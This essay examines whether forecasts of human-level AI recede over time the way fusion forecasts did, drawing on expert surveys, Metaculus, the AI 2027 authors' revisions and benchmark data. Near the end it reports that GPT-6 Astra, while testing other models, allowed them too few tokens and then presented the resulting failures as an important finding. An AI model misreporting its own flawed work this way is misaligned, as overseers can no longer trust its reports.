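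Psychologists have good evidence that detailed plans can mislead. In one experiment, people who described exactly how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who gave no details expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another experiment, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before, as they said they usually did.

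In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky accepted these results but denied that they apply to self-improving AI. He argued that past essays predict the next one because all of them are alike, and that farming and AI are not alike in that way. A LessWrong writer had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in a coming new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as easily group self-improving AI with the origin of life. He called this "reference class tennis", because each side picks the class that gives the answer it already wanted. He preferred to reason about causes, even though this would produce only vague predictions.

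Hanson answered that he had never meant to end the argument and that his case rested on much more than one extrapolation. He saw no sharp line between the two views. He thought the important test was whether the concepts someone uses have a good record, and he doubted that "intelligence" and "self-improving" did.

The skeptic's comparison does badly on Yudkowsky's barrel test, because fusion and flying cars stalled at different stages and so are not much like each other, let alone like AI. But the test would rule out almost any reference class for human-level AI, and Hanson's complaint still applies that arguments about causes can be wrong without anyone noticing when there is no record of past success to check them against. Trying several imperfect classes, as Davidson did, at least shows how much the forecast depends on which class is used.

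In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) says he thinks the term "outside view" does more harm than good. He lists things people now call by that name besides forecasting from a reference class of similar cases, such as extending trends, trusting expert surveys and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class, though all of them benefit from that method's good reputation. He advises people to name the method they are using.

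Some readers disagreed with Kokotajlo. One argued that people also misuse words like "truth", which is no reason to give them up. Another still found it useful to distinguish arguments based on patterns from arguments about how things work. They have a point, but Kokotajlo's advice helps with the fusion joke. By his standard the joke is an analogy, since it draws on a few loosely similar cases that people picked for their failure. Davidson's eleven technologies have the opposite fault because he picked them from successes, although he tried to allow for this.

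## Have forecasts of human-level AI been receding?

The expected date of human-level AI kept moving later from the 1960s to the 2010s, as the joke that AI is "always twenty years away" implies. Since 2020 most forecasters have moved their dates earlier, although some of the best-known forecasters moved theirs later again during 2025.

### Early optimism

In 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, forty years later, in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with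 the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky later said that the journalist, Brad Darrach, had misquoted him.

Other early forecasters expected a longer wait. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that within fifty years computers would be able to fool 30 percent of questioners in a short typed conversation. The statistician I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, thought people would probably build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the end of the century. In 1973 Donald Michie, who led AI research in Edinburgh, published a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Almost none of them expected a machine with adult human intelligence in less than 20 years, and they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

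Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed this history for Open Philanthropy in 2016, concluded that there was a peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, but that it was less extreme than the best-known predictions suggest. Simon's twenty-year prediction is much better remembered than Michie's survey.

The middle answer in that survey, 50 years, pointed to 2023. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey conducted forty years later, in 2012 and 2013, in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. The date had slipped about 22 years in 40, or 0.55 years per year. This figure is rough because the two surveys asked different people different questions, but it is lower than the 0.84 for fusion power over a similar period.

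### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

A larger collection of predictions fits the joke better. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of advanced AI, searched the literature back to the 1950s and found 257 predictions about AI. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The most common forecasts put it 15 to 25 years ahead.

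If the most common forecast in every decade is that human-level AI is about 20 years away, the typical predicted date gets one year later each year. This can happen without anyone changing their forecast, because people who expect it in 20 years are more likely to write about it than people who expect it in 150 years. Published predictions therefore overrepresent short forecasts.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular claim that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to benefit from it. If that were true, older writers should have predicted shorter waits than younger ones. The data did not support the claim.

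Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted result was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions, which suggested that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when human-level AI would arrive. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, found that this result came from a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains the mistake. One column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and 62 of the 95 entries had the label "expert authority", which meant roughly that the prediction relied on an expert's opinion instead of a stated argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently taken the label to mean that the person was an expert, which the data did not record. They agreed that the finding was an error.

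As a result, Darrach, the journalist who quoted Minsky, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, did not. The roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each counted as both an expert and a non-expert. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the predictors' occupations.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
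|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Every group except the last still favored dates 10 to 25 years ahead, so that part of the study still holds. But people who were trying to build AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose such dates. They may have known more, or the work may attract optimists. The groups are too small to show which explanation is correct, and none of these people's forecasts had yet come true.

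### Asking the same question again

Surveys also collect forecasts from researchers who would never publish one. Measuring a slip rate requires asking similar people the same question more than once, and AI Impacts has done this with researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated almost all the questions from a 2016 survey, and the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated them again. All three surveys asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which will exist when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

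| Survey | Even odds by | Years away | Slip rate since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2060 | 44 | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | About 0 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | −11 |

The forecast date did not change between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait for human-level AI shortened by six years, as it should for a technology on schedule. The date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Over the whole seven years the slip rate was about −1.8. If that rate continued, human-level AI would arrive around 2032, but a single jump between two surveys is too little evidence for that extrapolation.

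Some of the jump may come from a change in who answered. The 2022 survey had about 700 participants from two conferences, and the 2023 survey had 2,778 from six venues. Still, 13 years is a large change, and forecasts of full automation moved in the same direction.

Forecasts appear to recede if the series starts earlier, with Müller and Bostrom's survey, but differences between the surveys could easily account for the change. Müller and Bostrom's respondents expected high-level machine intelligence around 2045. In 2016, less than four years later, the researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected it around 2060, a slip of 15 years. Müller and Bostrom had included people who attended conferences on AGI, the most optimistic group in Armstrong's table. They also asked only for machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, which is easier than the AI Impacts standard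 of doing every task better and more cheaply.

For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) ran the only survey that followed up with earlier respondents. In 2019 they contacted everyone who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them with their earlier answers. As a group, these researchers had moved their date from 2062 to 2076, a slip rate of about 4. With so few people the change was not statistically significant, but it is the best direct evidence that some experts' dates were receding.

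In the same survey, researchers expected many specific achievements sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had. The date by which they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Someone could expect faster progress on novels and slower progress on everything else without contradicting themselves, but it's more likely that most respondents didn't work out their date for human-level AI from the abilities it would need. If so, their forecasts may be slow to reflect progress on those abilities.

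### What the wording does

The AI Impacts surveys also asked when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, the researchers surveyed gave even odds of this happening by 2116, but even odds of machines doing every task by 2047. Occupations consist of tasks, so this 69-year gap is very hard to defend.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research institute RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the gap by noting that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey question was whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would adopt them. A simpler explanation is that "every task" makes people think of things computers already do well, while "every occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers.

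Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 50 percent, and others for the chance within a fixed number of years. Zhang and colleagues used both forms and found that people who had to name a year predicted waits 57 percent shorter than people who had to give a chance. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia also predicted waits about half as long as those who had been undergraduates in North America.

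The same survey answers can yield different dates, because each person supplies only three points and an analyst has to draw a curve through them, then combine everyone's curves. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgment. Zhang and colleagues got 2058 when they applied their own method to the 2016 data. Starting from 2058, the slip rate from 2016 to 2022 would be 0.3 instead of about 0.

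These problems distort the dates more than the slip rates. If a question makes everyone's answer 15 years too early in every round, the error cancels out when one round's date is subtracted from another's. The 2023 survey is therefore better evidence that researchers changed their minds than that human-level AI will arrive in 2047.

Skeptics often cite another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran in 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. This is evidence against the view that AI companies need only more chips and data, but it doesn't show when researchers expect AGI, since someone who believes that AGI needs a new idea can still expect that idea to be found by 2030.

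In 2026, experts who share a definition of human-level AI can still give late dates for it. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel consists of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date in spring 2026 was 2050. That is 24 years ahead, close to the joke's twenty, so some respected forecasters support the skeptics. Lee contrasts the panel's forecast with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI.

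### Nine years earlier each year, then three years later

Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts for accuracy, has had a question open since August 2020 on when the first general AI system will be devised. To qualify, a system must pass several tests, including one of robotic skill, so cognitive ability alone is not enough. In 2020 the median forecast was around 2070, about 50 years away. By February 2025 it was April 2030, with the middle half of forecasts running from 2026 to 2038 (Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020)). The median had moved about 40 years earlier in four and a half years, a slip rate of almost −9.

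Over the next year the median date moved three years later, to April 2033, according to a copy of the page that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026. A date that was always twenty years away would have moved one year later.

Metaculus also has a question about a weaker form of general AI. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a forecast of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020.

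Sarma and colleagues find it reassuring that forecasts from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier, and they treat these methods as independent evidence. But the forecasters read the same news and each other's forecasts, and all of them saw ChatGPT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked in isolation.

### The authors of *AI 2027* change their minds

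In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes vastly superhuman by the end of 2027. They have since published every revision of their dates, so their forecasts are unusually easy to track.

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of "AI 2027" began in January 2024. By April 2025 his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The scenario followed the course of events they considered most likely, in which AGI arrives earlier than their median dates.

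AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists both men's median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
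| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The first two entries for Kokotajlo are Lifland's guesses, based on the chance Kokotajlo gave to AI matching people by 2040. From then until the end of 2022, Kokotajlo's date moved more than 40 years earlier. It stayed at 2027 for two years, then slipped by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026. Lifland's date slipped by a similar amount in nine months. He cites as reasons corrections to their forecasting model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down.

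This was a real retreat of about three years, but some newspapers exaggerated it by comparing the old most likely year with a new median, and others presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's. The headline above Voss's article says that Kokotajlo had moved his AGI forecast to 2034, but his median that January was the end of 2030.

In April 2026 they reversed direction and moved their AGI dates about a year and a half earlier (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). They also forecast an easier milestone, the "automated coder", reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

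Part of the reason was a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo now thought this length was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also lowered the length he considered necessary for an automated coder from three years of human work to one. That change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months, because tripling the length takes about 1.6 doublings of 4 months each.

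By August the group had a second method, which starts from how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, give a simple version with Kokotajlo's estimates:

1. AI now makes programmers twice as fast, so the gain over working without it is 1.
2. An automated coder would make them about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19.
3. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings.
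4. If the gain doubles every 5 months, this takes 21 months, which ends in May 2028.

METR had measured a speedup of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, though it believed these figures were too low. If the starting speedup is 1.1, the initial gain is 0.1, the calculation needs 7.6 doublings, and the automated coder arrives in late 2029. Misjudging how useful AI is today can therefore move the date by a year and a half, even if the growth rate is right.

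Their full forecasts in August show how much three people who share a model can disagree.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Even odds by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They also changed what they were forecasting. According to the fuller text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, their dates from August on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. Some of them already assumed this. For any who had not, the new assumption makes the date earlier without any new evidence about AI.

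The largest revision came on November 10, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and had guessed that AI itself caused roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November.

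All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent. Simple extrapolations of several trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher.

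This forecast depends heavily on one report. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and its 80 percent figure was a guess. If Anthropic's true speedup is near the bottom of that range, there was much less reason for the November revision. The forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modeling errors.

### What the revisions have in common

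The table collects the changes for which the question stayed roughly the same.

| Forecast | Period | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | 2016 to 2022 | About 0 |
| AI Impacts surveys | 2022 to 2023 | −11 |
| 49 recontacted researchers | 2016 to 2019 | 4 |
| Metaculus | 2020 to February 2025 | −9 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 to February 2026 | 3 |
| Kokotajlo | 2018 to January 2025 | About −6.5 |
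| Kokotajlo | January 2025 to January 2026 | 3.4 |
| Kokotajlo | January to April 2026 | About −6 |

None of these forecasts recedes by a year every year, the way the date in the fusion joke does. Careful forecasters should avoid such a predictable pattern, because if they expect to choose a later date next year, they should choose it now. Forecasters who respond to evidence would be expected to revise their dates in both directions.

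Between 2020 and early 2025, forecasts repeatedly moved earlier, which suggests the opposite mistake of predicting dates that are too late. Metaculus forecasters could have noticed this pattern in 2022 and corrected for it. But someone who did the same in early 2025 would have expected the date to move earlier again just before forecasters pushed it back three years.

The skeptic's best argument is how much the Metaculus forecasts have changed. Human-level AI can't really have come 40 years closer in less than five years and then moved three years away, so at least one of the forecasts must have been badly wrong, and nobody can yet say which.

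### Who was right about the past 18 months?

Nobody can score forecasts of human-level AI until it arrives, but AI forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 24, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares many of them with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public did worst, because they expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's reckoning, events they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

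| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd, who expected more than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd, also above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes 3-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | April 2026 |
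| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | *AI 2027* | About $65 billion |
| AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 5.7% |

The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers, and their median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The forecast was less than two years old, and it now looks about 28 years too late. Herbert Simon made the opposite error in 1957, when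 he predicted that a computer would prove an important new theorem within ten years.

Todd also criticized his own forecasts. He had given only a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent speedup in AI progress would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When AI improves steadily, a low score can double at regular intervals, so going from 2 to 4 percent takes as much progress as going from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects only two more will guess far too low.

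*AI 2027* did better than most forecasts, though progress was slower than it predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. With more data they raised this estimate to 75 percent, and in August they put it between 70 and 90 percent.

These percentages convert into slip rates. If AI covers nine months of the scenario in each calendar year, a pace of 75 percent, a forecaster who keeps expecting the scenario's own pace from now on will have to move every remaining date three months later each year. That is a slip rate of 0.25, and a pace of 65 percent gives 0.35. Progress that fell short of the most aggressive well-known scenario was thus still much closer to schedule than fusion has been.

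Not everything moved faster than expected. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. His forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

Todd has a stake in the result, because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. He also chose which forecasts to score. But he included his own failures, and LEAP had recorded many of the forecasts in advance. A bigger limitation is that the errors are correlated, because better models raise mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue together.

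### Why good scores don't give a date

A forecaster can predict every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive, because nobody knows which score would amount to it. For example, *AI 2027* says it is unclear what length of task, on METR's measure, an automated coder would need to handle, or whether any finite length would be enough.

If AI only needs to handle longer tasks to reach human level, and the doubling time is four months, even a tenfold error about the necessary length moves the date by only about 13 months. But human-level AI may also need an ability that task length doesn't measure, such as judging which research problem is worth working on. Then the measured length could grow for decades without reaching the goal, as fusion's triple product did.

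Tests also tend to cover work that can be marked right or wrong, such as mathematical proofs and computer programs. Much of what people do at work can't be graded this way, so a forecast of progress on FrontierMath is at best indirect evidence of when AI will be able to do it. Revenue is a better measure in this respect because customers pay only for what they find useful, but it measures how widely useful AI has spread rather than whether AI has reached human level. A company could earn $100 billion a year from systems that help with a twentieth of everyone's work but can't replace most workers.

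The scoring weakens the skeptical argument that people who expect rapid progress are just repeating what AI companies tell them, because the companies' leaders were more accurate than the superforecasters over these 18 months. However, the leaders were judging work already under way in their own laboratories, and inside knowledge of next year's model helps them less with a question about 2035.

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate new ones against. Superforecasters and many experts underestimated progress on almost every measure that Todd checked, which is a reason to suspect that LEAP's date of 2050 is too late. But everyone, from Simon onward, who predicted human-level AI by a date that has now passed was too early.

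## Does AI progress since 2012 fit the pattern or break it?

The comparison also depends on whether AI has been developing more like fusion or more like solar panels. The current run of progress began in 2012 with a contest called ImageNet. Programs learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network that missed on 15.3 percent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 percent for the best rival. Within three years the winning programs made fewer mistakes than a person who had practiced the task.

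As in speech recognition, the method was decades old but had lacked enough data and fast enough computers. Krizhevsky used two graphics cards made for video games. AI companies have since used the same approach on a much larger scale. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 40 million times as much computation as training the 2012 network.

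### AI on the six features

AI does better than fusion and flying cars, and about as well as solar panels, on the features that seemed to help other technologies arrive.

| Feature | Fusion | Flying cars | Solar panels | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial versions worth paying for | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Short build-and-test cycles | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost falls with volume | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Partly |
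| Funding grows with progress | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Measured quantity tracks the goal | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Room in law, infrastructure and the market | Unknown | No | Partly | Partly |

AI is still far from human-level, but it has paying customers of a kind fusion has never had. More than a billion people use it, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning $100 billion a year. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that companies selling AI models already account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so the market has room to grow.

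New models also come quickly. OpenAI released the first GPT in 2018 and its numbered successors in 2019, 2020, 2023, 2025 and 2026. The gap between them grew to more than two years after GPT-3, as it might at the start of a fusion-like slowdown, then shrank to 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6. Smaller updates come even faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, according to Le Recul's *GPT-6 Astra vs Fable 5.1* (2026), and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later. By contrast, the builders of ITER, the international fusion reactor, expect to take 29 years from starting construction to burning fusion fuel.

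The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen much faster than the price of solar panels did. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2025, the lowest price of a model that could match GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (fragments of words) in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024, a factor of nearly 300 in two years. Solar panels took about half a century to become a thousand times cheaper. The best models are getting cheaper too. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 costs considerably less than Fable 5.1 and writes up to 30 percent faster.

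AI gets only "partly" for cost because its costs did not fall through Wright's law, in which makers save money through practice. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing. Running it became cheaper because engineers designed better chips and found ways to get the same answers from smaller models. Prices per token can also mislead. Le Recul found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the same price per token, but one cost twice as much for the same task. People who want the best results also now use far more tokens. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, programs that write and test software on their own.

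### Money and computing power

Investment has grown along with the technology. The economist Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that the United States spends about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them, or about 2.5 percent of the economy. He notes in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this already exceeds the telecom boom of the late 1990s. At that rate, the country spends as much on data centers in six days as private fusion companies have ever raised. The whole American fusion plan of 1976 would cost, at today's prices, about as much as one month of data center spending.

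Growth in computing power has slowed, however. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At that rate it still doubles every nine months, but spending cannot keep doubling for long. Three more doublings would take it from 2.5 to 20 percent of the American economy. After that, AI companies would have to rely on better chips and methods, or on an economy that AI had made much larger.

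Investors could also lose patience earlier. On July 23, 2026, the seven largest American technology companies lost about $800 billion in market value, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alphabet, Google's parent, had just reported strong revenue but had spent more cash than it took in. American fusion budgets collapsed when oil became cheap, and AI could likewise lose funding for reasons that have little to do with its technical progress.

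AI companies face fewer legal restrictions than Moulton Taylor, the inventor of the Aerocar, did. They can release a chatbot without the sort of certificate an air taxi needs, and their customers already own phones and computers. Shortages are a more immediate limit. Carollo and colleagues found that the data center boom had raised the price of memory chips. Data centers also need electricity, and American spending on power construction rose only 6 percent in a year, by Furman's figures. Governments may yet intervene, and some people in the industry would welcome it. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown.

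### Three measures of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one scale, on which no score corresponds to human-level AI. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 164 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162 (Jaeho Lee, Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since passed all three. The single score doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra trailed Fable 5.1 on software and made up for it with its lead on mathematics.

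METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the best model's horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025 and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. With a revised set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second.

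Independent checks mostly support the trend but not the exact horizon lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in METR's human times, which arises partly because some people failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

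Increasing the time horizon by the same factor isn't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made some of the early growth easier, but the best models passed 30 minutes in 2025, so it can't explain the growth since then.

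ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI can learn something new. A model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 percent. Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent. In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the foundation's Greg Kamradt says the model beat the human efficiency benchmark on 96 percent of the levels. Scores depend heavily on how the testers connect a model to the games, though. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one.

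### The case that the pattern still holds

Skeptics can argue that AI tests have the same fault as fusion's triple product, which measured progress in the physics but not how close fusion was to a working power plant. Nearly all the tests use tasks that a computer can grade.

METR accepts much of this criticism. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's tasks as much "cleaner" than real paid work, which often involves other people and has no automatic score. The models did substantially worse when METR's staff judged the quality of the whole result instead of running an automatic check. In November 2026, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI tests for METR. METR's employees found none of them useful,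 according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI's staff tested models on jobs they do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard they expect of each other. In October 2026 the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A manager would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

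*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six models met the staff standard on any task, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, a 17-point difference in the quality of their work that their roughly equal index scores don't show.

The result is a little less damning than it sounds. Before the October round, Epoch removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try and the staff had started using it for that. If Epoch drops each task that a model masters, models will always fail the tasks that remain. Fable 5.2 also scored 17 points higher than the model it replaced ten weeks earlier. If the two rounds are comparable, models are improving quickly at this kind of work too.

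Data from inside the AI companies raises another doubt. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. Extending METR's trend gave 26.7 hours as the length of task that the best models in September would complete 80 percent of the time. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes.

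The 12-minute figure seems hard to reconcile with another figure from OpenAI. According to Udinmwen, the company's agents complete 46 percent of research tasks that take people two to four hours. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in any minute, and completed half of three-hour tasks, it would complete 80 percent of tasks lasting about 58 minutes. A figure of 12 minutes suggests that agents fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length. They may lack information that a colleague would have, or the task may be impossible. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. If they are common, his ratios exaggerate the gap, but even a tenfold gap would make METR's trend a poor guide to everyday work.

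### The missing productivity boom

If AI could do most cognitive work, economists would expect a surge in output per worker, and so far they haven't seen one. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". He calculates that the data center boom has raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment, or by 0.6 percent counting the accompanying rise in the stock market. Those figures measure the effect of spending on AI rather than of using it. According to 冯, Furman estimated in July that AI had added about half a percentage point in total to productivity growth since 2019. Carollo and colleagues also found a small effect, and they think the recent rise in productivity has causes that predate generative AI.

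Furman expects AI to help raise annual productivity growth from about 1.5 to 2.5 percent, far below the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley imagine. Output per hour doubles in 47 years at 1.5 percent growth, 28 years at 2.5 percent, and about seven years at 10 percent.

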